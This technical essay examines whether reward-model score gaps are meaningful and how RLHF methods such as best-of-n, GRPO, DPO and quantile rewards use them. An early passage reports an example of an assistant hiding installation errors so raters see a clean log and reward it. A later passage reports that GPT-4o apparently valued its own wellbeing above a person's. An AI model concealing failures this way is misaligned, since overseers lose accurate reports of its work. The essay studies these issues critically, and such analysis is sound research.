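In a companion theorem, Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between fragments of behaviour fix the rewards of all possible moves, with a zero as well as a unit. Raters can compare any two fragments, including a single step against an empty fragment, whose return is zero. A rater would choose the second step over the empty fragment 73% of the time if its reward is 1 and 27% of the time if its reward is −1. For text, however, a rater who compares a response with a blank page is judging the blank page as an answer too, so the blank page's utility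 isn't automatically zero.

Even the returns may be wrong if raters don't see everything. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant that installs software can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 whether or not the error is visible, and an untouched system is worth 0. A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is untouched and a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so they value the log at −1. The rater will choose the clean log over a visible failure about 98% of the time, and the reward model will learn a gap of 4, although the true gap is 0 when the clean log hides a failure.

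Knowing the rater's beliefs may not be enough to correct this. Raising the value of an untouched system by 1 and lowering the value of a hidden failure by 4 leaves the value of a clean log unchanged, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity, and show that it disappears in some environments but can allow arbitrarily large losses in others.

### Different scores for equally good answers

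Viswanathan and colleagues asked reward models to score answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The tournament has singles and doubles events, so several answers are correct. The first version of Skywork gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 |
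| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 |

Djokovic leads Farah by 18 points. Under the logistic link, raters would have to choose Djokovic about 66 million times for every time they chose Farah. Farah also scores below Sock, who didn't win. Cabal and Farah won the same match as partners, but their scores are almost 4 points apart.

To test this more widely, Viswanathan and colleagues used the part of RewardBench 2 in which prompts have several acceptable answers. They counted two scores as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread of scores on that prompt. This criterion is a ratio of gaps within one prompt, so it doesn't depend on the prompt's constant or unit. They then ran each reward model several times with a few of its neurons randomly switched off to estimate how much each score varied, and grouped answers whose scores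 probably lay within a threshold of each other.

| Reward model | Better answer ahead | Equal answers tied | Better answer ahead, grouped | Equal answers tied, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

The original models almost always scored better answers higher, but they also gave different scores to more than half of the pairs of equally good answers. The order of their scores is therefore much more reliable than the gaps between them. Grouping helps with ties, though it lowers GRM's accuracy by 14 percentage points when one answer is better. It also discards the original gaps, because each group gets a whole number according to its rank. A developer who uses those numbers as rewards is assuming that the step from bad to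 acceptable is worth as much as the step from acceptable to excellent.

The study assumes that all acceptable answers are equally good, which is a judgment about utility rather than a record of choices. Raters might prefer Djokovic because they recognise his name, in which case a gap in his favour would be a correct prediction of their preferences. Viswanathan and colleagues regard such preferences as artefacts that a reward model should ignore. However, no plausible preference for famous players explains an 18-point gap.

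### Do gaps predict choice rates?

A gap of 1 predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. A researcher can check this by counting how often they do so in held-out pairs with predicted gaps near 1. The scores are *calibrated* if the predicted and actual rates match for gaps of every size.

Standard benchmarks count how often the better response gets the higher score, so they don't test calibration. The best reward models reach 94% on RewardBench and 84% on RewardBench 2, according to Viswanathan and colleagues, and doubling every gap between scores would leave these figures unchanged. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven language models in four domains, and the utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Doubling the gaps between utilities wouldn't change that figure either,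 so it is good evidence of a stable order but little evidence of the size of the gaps.

A reward model can be well calibrated on average and still make large errors on individual pairs. Suppose it predicts a gap of 1 for every pair, while raters choose the favoured response 96% of the time on half the prompts and 50% of the time on the other half. The overall rate is 73%, as predicted, but the true gaps are about 3.2 and 0. A researcher would need repeated labels on individual pairs to find the error. With 100 labels on a pair whose true rate is 73%, the estimated gap would still be uncertain by about half a point either way.

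Numerical judgments allow a different check. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility measured in dollars can reproduce language models' average judgments of offers, each of which pairs an item with a price. It finds that none can. Even if the judgments had passed, the result would have applied only to the items and wording tested.

### Exchange rates from language models' own choices

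A language model can answer the same question many times, so a researcher can measure its choice rates far more easily than a person's. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected choices from 23 language models over 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each question asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer, and each pair was presented in both orders. The researchers then fitted a utility with a mean and a spread to each outcome, much as Fang and colleagues do for responses. Any two outcomes can appear in the same question, so comparisons can link all 500 and give them a common zero and unit.

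Mazeika and colleagues also checked the utility gaps against gambles. If a model follows expected utility, an even chance of $100 or nothing should have a utility halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. The average error was smaller for more capable models. This check provides the kind of second measurement needed alongside choice rates. It is weaker evidence when the outcomes in a gamble have similar utilities, because almost any smooth transformation of the scale would then keep the error small.

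To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted the curve

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

for each country. The *exchange rate* between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as a given number in the other. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives from the United States for 1 from Japan. By the same method, it placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

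An exchange rate does not require a cardinal scale. If 10 American lives and 1 Japanese life have equal utilities, they remain equal under every increasing transformation. A researcher could find the rate directly by raising the number of American lives until the model chose each option half the time. The fitted curve, a ln N + b, estimates utilities for numbers of lives N that nobody tested. If both countries have the same slope a, and b is higher by d for Japan, the rate is e^(d/a), so small errors in the fit can change the rate substantially.

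| Difference d | Slope a | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.30 | 10 |
| 0.69 | 0.15 | 100 |

If all the spreads are 1, the model in both rows would choose one Japanese life over one American life about 69% of the time. The exchange rate is ten times as high in the second row only because the model responds half as strongly to the number of people. A model that slightly favoured one country and ignored numbers would have an infinite exchange rate. A reader who sees only "100 to 1" can't tell strong favouritism from insensitivity to numbers.

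The rates also depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the same choices in five settings: a plain question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. The models could reason before answering. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of 10 into about 4 or 25. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities had been stable when the wording, language or option labels changed, but those changes don't give the model a different task. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the plain question is one more context, and that answers to it are no better a guide to the model's real values than answers in the other settings.

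Another objection is that the question is ambiguous. The prompt presents each option as an observation about the world and doesn't state what happens to the people in the other option. A model might therefore be comparing two pieces of news, while the researchers interpret its answer as a decision about whom to save. When one critic reran the experiment with both groups' fates stated in each option, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker.

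The answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues posed open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many options, but the utilities still fail to predict many of the answers. To show that GPT-4o would trade lives at ten to one, researchers would need to observe it in tasks where its output determines who is saved.

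## Which training methods depend on the size of rewards?

Methods for improving a language model with reward-model scores differ in how much information they use from the scores. To classify them, we change the rewards and check whether the resulting model changes. If a method gives the same result after any increasing transformation of the rewards, it uses only the order of the responses, so errors in the sizes of the score gaps can't affect it.

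| Method | Use of the rewards | Changes that leave the result the same |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | pick the highest-scoring of n responses | any increasing function, which can differ between prompts |
| Training with a KL penalty | maximise average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model | a constant for each prompt; one factor for all rewards and the penalty |
| The same, with batch normalisation | first standardise rewards across many prompts | one positive affine transformation for all prompts |
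| GRPO | standardise rewards separately for each prompt | a positive affine transformation, which can differ between prompts |
| Rank, win-rate and quantile methods | replace each reward with its position among responses to the prompt | any increasing function, which can differ between prompts |

DPO starts from the raters' choices and takes no rewards, so its result depends on the link function instead.

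### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

Best-of-n selection draws n responses from a fixed language model and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the model writes A, B and C with equal probability, and A scores highest and C lowest. Best-of-2 returns A if at least one draw is A, which happens 5/9 of the time. It returns C only if both draws are C, which happens 1/9 of the time, and it returns B the remaining 3/9. These probabilities are the same whatever the sizes of the gaps between their scores.

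Training usually maximises the average reward minus b times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. This divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's responses, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained and base models give to response y. For a single prompt, the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/b)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To verify this, we solve the formula for r(y) and substitute it into the objective, which becomes b·ln Z minus b times the divergence of π from π*. Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the maximum.

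Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt multiplies each exponential and Z by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. Doubling both the rewards and b also leaves the policy unchanged. Other increasing transformations of the rewards generally change it, as the example shows for b = 1.

| Rewards of C, B, A | KL-penalised policy | Best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 | 1/9, 3/9, 5/9 |
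| 0, 1, 1.5 | 0.12, 0.33, 0.55 | 1/9, 3/9, 5/9 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 1/9, 3/9, 5/9 |

Training multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(gap/b), where gap is the difference between their rewards and b is the penalty weight. Halpern and colleagues warn that a weak penalty therefore magnifies small errors in the rewards. A mistaken gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.1 when b is 1, but by about 150 when b is 0.02. A penalty weight is also meaningful only relative to the reward model's scale. With a weight suited to a Skywork reward model, training would barely change the language model if the rewards came from ArmoRM, whose scale is far smaller.

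### Normalisation in PPO and GRPO

Liu and colleagues describe proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as a practical way to solve this problem approximately. PPO samples responses, makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely, and limits how much each update can change the model. How strongly it raises or lowers a response's likelihood depends on the *advantage*, which is the reward minus the predicted reward.

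Developers often normalise reward model scores because different models use different units. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives this reason for subtracting the mean of each training batch and dividing by its standard deviation, in an algorithm simpler than PPO. Dividing the rewards by a standard deviation of s shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as changing the penalty weight from b to b·s would. If a developer instead adds the penalty to the rewards before normalising, that balance stays the same and only the size of the update changes.

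Batch normalisation also makes the result depend on each prompt's additive constant, which comparisons don't determine. Suppose a batch has two prompts, each with responses that score 0, 1 and 3, so the standard deviation is 1.25. If the reward model adds 100 to every score on the second prompt, it fits the raters' choices equally well, but the standard deviation rises to 50. Every normalised gap shrinks by a factor of 40, which makes the penalty 40 times as strong relative to the rewards.

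Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids depending on the overall scale of rewards by normalising them separately for each prompt. It samples a group of responses to the prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

| Rewards of C, B, A | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 |
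| 0, 0.01, 0.03 | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 |
| 0, 1, 1.5 | −1.34, 0.27, 1.07 |

The first two rows are identical, so a trivial difference in reward pushes the model as hard as one a hundred times as large. In effect, GRPO gives each prompt its own unit, even if the reward model had a common one. The developer can then no longer compare the sizes of gaps across prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem depends on that information being missing. GRPO does keep the ratios of gaps within a prompt, so the third row differs. With only two responses, the advantages are always −1 and 1, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that only the sign of the gap remains.

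GRPO became popular for mathematics, where a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares it in this setting with Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which changes which groups contribute to the update. If a share p of the answers is correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it gives more weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division can shrink advantages by a factor of nearly 3 in groups of 8 and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. The reduction is greatest when only one answer is correct or only one is wrong. A developer who thinks every problem matters equally might want the extra weight. With reward-model scores,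 however, a small standard deviation may only mean that the responses are equally good.

### How DPO depends on the logistic link

Solving the KL formula for the reward gives r(y) = b·ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + b·ln Z. Since Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. DPO therefore replaces the reward gap in the logistic model with b times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). It then adjusts the language model π to predict the raters' choices.

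If raters choose A over B 70% of the time and the model fits this rate exactly, training multiplies the base model's odds of A over B by (70/30)^(1/b), which is 2.3 for b = 1 and almost 4,800 for b = 0.1. A different link would give a different policy. For example, if b = 1 and a normal link is scaled to agree with the logistic one at a choice rate of 60%, a choice rate of 99% would multiply the odds by 41 instead of 99.

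Choices determine the reward gap between two responses only relative to the prompt's noise level q. DPO therefore acts as if the penalty weight were b·q instead of b, so it moves the model less on prompts where raters are erratic. If a pair has only one label, long training can push the rejected response's probability towards zero, however large b is.

A developer who has rewards and trusts their size can use REBEL, which fits the difference in log-ratios to the reward gap. This step needs no link function, although the reward model that produced the gap may have been trained with one.

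### Win rates and quantiles

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each reward with the response's win rate, the probability that it outscores a new response from the base model, with ties counting half. In the example with three equally likely responses, the win rates of C, B and A are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, however far apart their rewards are. With a KL penalty of b = 1, the policy gives them probabilities of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45, and with b = 0.2 it gives them 0.03, 0.15 and 0.82. The developer can still choose how far the policy moves from the base model by setting b, but the size of the rewards no longer affects that distance.

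An earlier method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), has the same objective. Replacing the win rate with its logarithm reproduces best-of-n. With b = 1, each response's base probability is multiplied by its win rate, and win rates in the proportions 1:3:5 give exactly the 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 of best-of-2. Balashankar and colleagues also show that if a developer plans to select among several responses after training, the best training reward is a different transformation of the win rate. Their versions beat other methods by 3–8% on win rates measured after this selection.

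Win rates limit the effect of extreme scores on training. Because they lie between 0 and 1, training can't change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of exp(1/b). But win rates depend on what the base model writes. If it writes C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each, the win rates are 0.49 for C, 0.985 for B and 0.995 for A. A then leads B by only 0.01, even if A is correct and B contains a dangerous error.

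Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use a similar transformation to calculate Z, which is the average of exp(r/b) over the base model's responses. With raw rewards, rare high scores dominate this average. For normally distributed rewards and b = 0.1, they estimate that a reasonable approximation would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. If we replace each reward with its quantile among the base model's responses, the new rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and

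Z = b(exp(1/b) − 1).

With b = 0.1, this is about 2,200. Training should make a response at the top of the ranking 10 times as likely as before and reduce one in the middle to 7% of its original probability. Each target involves only one response, so the method can learn from single responses instead of pairs. Matrenok and colleagues call this learning from absolute rewards, but the quantile shows only where a response ranks among the base model's answers to that prompt.

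### Do gaps within a prompt help?

Training on ranks tests whether the sizes of the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt carry useful information. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) give the best response in each group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and space the others evenly between them. They compared this method with GRPO on Qwen3 models of three sizes, using groups of eight responses and GPT-5 as the judge. At the largest size, the model trained on ranks won 52–61% of the comparisons on summarisation and 46–59% on chat, depending on the training step and sampling temperature. The rank-based models reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

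Part of GOPO's improvement over GRPO could come from larger updates. For a group of G responses, the average squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) under GOPO, or about 1.7 for eight responses. Larger advantages give rewards more weight relative to the KL penalty, and Choi and colleagues report that the rank-based models drifted from the original faster. One could separate the effect of update size from that of using ranks by multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.3 (the square root of 1.7) and repeating the comparison.

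*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses reward models that write out a judgment of two responses. The reward is commonly the probability the model gives to its verdict, but this tends to be close to 1 once the model has reasoned its way to a decision. Rewarding each response by the number of others it beats instead raised the score on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 35.8% to 41.3%. Wang and colleagues argue that rewards should reflect how much better one response is than another, and that win counts do this. However, in any consistent ranking of three responses the counts are 0, 1 and 2, whether the top two are nearly equal or far apart. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using verdict probabilities as rewards, but it doesn't show that win counts measure how much better one response is than another.

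*RankBuffer* (2026) spaces ranks evenly between −1 and 1 and uses them as rewards in GRPO. It also adds a reward for following the required format, so the range determines how much a better rank is worth compared with correct formatting. Without the format reward, GRPO's standardisation would cancel the choice of range. A developer who combines several goals therefore still needs a unit, even when using ranks.

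Matrenok and colleagues also compared quantile rewards with two methods that learn from pairs, DPO and REBEL, on LeetCode programming problems where the reward was the share of tests passed. The average pass rate was 32.7% for quantile rewards, 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL. REBEL uses the size of reward gaps, but it also trains on pairs while the quantile method trains on single responses, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring the size of rewards.

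*HumorGen* (2026) gives a reason to preserve the size of the gaps between rewards. It rewards jokes using Elo ratings, which are calculated from pairwise contests, and a few jokes score far above the rest. The researchers initially used standardised ratings rather than ranks because ranks would discard information about how strongly some jokes were preferred.

### Does a common unit across prompts help?

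Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes larger reward gaps produce larger updates again. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tests this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Without the division, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the Arena-Hard creative writing score from 61.1% to 68.1%. The responses also became slightly more varied. The division had little effect on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

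Dividing scores by their standard deviation amplifies noise when the true rewards on a prompt are close together. Suppose the error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 2, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.1 after the division. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1, the total is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.9 after the division. The model then learns mostly from errors in the scores, and its updates are as strong as on any other prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update, which is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

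For probability forecasts, the division can change which answer earns the most reward. The Brier score penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model samples the forecasts 0.7 and 0.9.

| Outcome | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | GRPO advantage of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.09 | −0.01 | 1 |
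| Event doesn't happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.4 |

The honest forecast has the higher average reward, but GRPO favours the overconfident one because it earns the higher reward more often. *AlphaBet* (2026) found this kind of overconfidence in practice when it trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events with and without dividing rewards by their standard deviation. With the division, the model's probabilities got progressively worse, but it picked the right outcome about as often.

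Other experiments support normalisation or find little difference:

- In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, with rewards for correctness and format. Removing the division cut correctly formatted answers from 76% to none, while average accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, did better on both.
- *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) found that removing its own normalisation of rewards for each prompt lowered the quality of responses from every model tested.
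- In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), four variants of GRPO on school mathematics had average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%, with differences of up to 1.8 points between two runs of the same variant.

These results don't show whether a reward model's scores have a meaningful common unit. Removing the division could help because large gaps matter more, or only because they contain proportionally less noise. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the score gaps with payments or other direct judgments of how much each prompt matters.

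### When best-of-n prefers noisy scores

Methods that use only order are safe from errors in the size of gaps, but not from errors in the order itself. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study this for best-of-n. Let Q(u) be the average true utility of responses at quantile u of the scores. The average true utility of the selected response is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

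As n grows, best-of-n sampling puts more of its weight, n·uⁿ⁻¹ at score quantile u, on the highest-scoring responses. With n = 64, the selected response comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time, so the selection can be poor even if the reward model ranks most responses well.

Suppose half of a model's responses are good, with a true utility of 1, and half are poor, with a true utility of 0. The reward model's score for each response is the true utility plus a normally distributed error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for good responses and 2 for poor ones, perhaps because poor responses fail in ways the reward model has rarely seen. When a good response is compared with a poor one, the good one scores higher 69% of the time.

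| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected response is good | 50% | 59% | 54% | 20% | 1% |

A small n helps, but by n = 16 the selected response is much worse than a random choice. A score of 3 is four standard deviations above the average for good responses but only one and a half above the average for poor ones, so nearly all the very high scores belong to poor responses. Gui and colleagues prove that when the errors are normal but have different spreads, the selected response's true utility approaches that of the responses with the widest spread as n grows. If those responses are worse than average, selection with a large enough n is worse than random selection. When the errors have the same normal distribution for all responses, increasing n never lowers the average true utility of the selected response.

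No increasing transformation of the scores can fix this for best-of-n. The same problem affects a KL-penalised policy, but here the size of the rewards matters. With b = 1, training on the raw scores in this example reduces the share of good responses to 29%, because a few poor responses have very high scores, while training on quantiles raises it to 54%. Training on quantiles also changes the model less at a given b, and as b shrinks, it too favours the poor responses at the top of the ranking.

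Gui and colleagues found such failures rare in real data. They examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average, and all six involved programming. With the reward model Starling-7B, best-of-32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random response. The top scores were unreliable in these cases, but the results don't establish that uneven noise was the cause.

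Ordinary ranking accuracy and a statistic based on the top scores were about equally good at predicting which combinations would benefit from a smaller n. But in simulations with uneven noise, best-of-n could fail even when the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly. A developer who plans to use a large n therefore needs to check the top-scoring responses directly.

### Which magnitudes are worth keeping?

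The case for discarding reward magnitudes is strongest for reward models trained on single choices. The gaps between these models' scores depend on the assumed link function and the length of training, and can be large even between equally good answers, as in the Wimbledon example. Magnitudes are most worth keeping when their unit comes from outside the comparisons, as with the Brier score or the share of tests a program passes, because standardising such rewards discards information the developer already had.

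Ranks share a weakness with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because both can turn near-ties into full-sized updates. Choi and colleagues regard this as a benefit, since small differences in score can be reliable, but the experiments with Llama suggest that it does harm when those differences are mostly noise. Choi and colleagues compared ranks with standardised rewards, so their results don't show that ranks would beat rewards that are only centred on each prompt's mean.

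A developer can also handle the reward gaps within a prompt separately from the importance of different prompts. For example, they could compute advantages from the ranks within each prompt, then multiply them by a weight for how much is at stake in that prompt. A correction to a medical answer would then count for more than two spelling fixes, even if the reward model's gaps were unreliable on all three prompts. The weights would have to come from payments, direct comparisons of improvements or the developer's own judgment.
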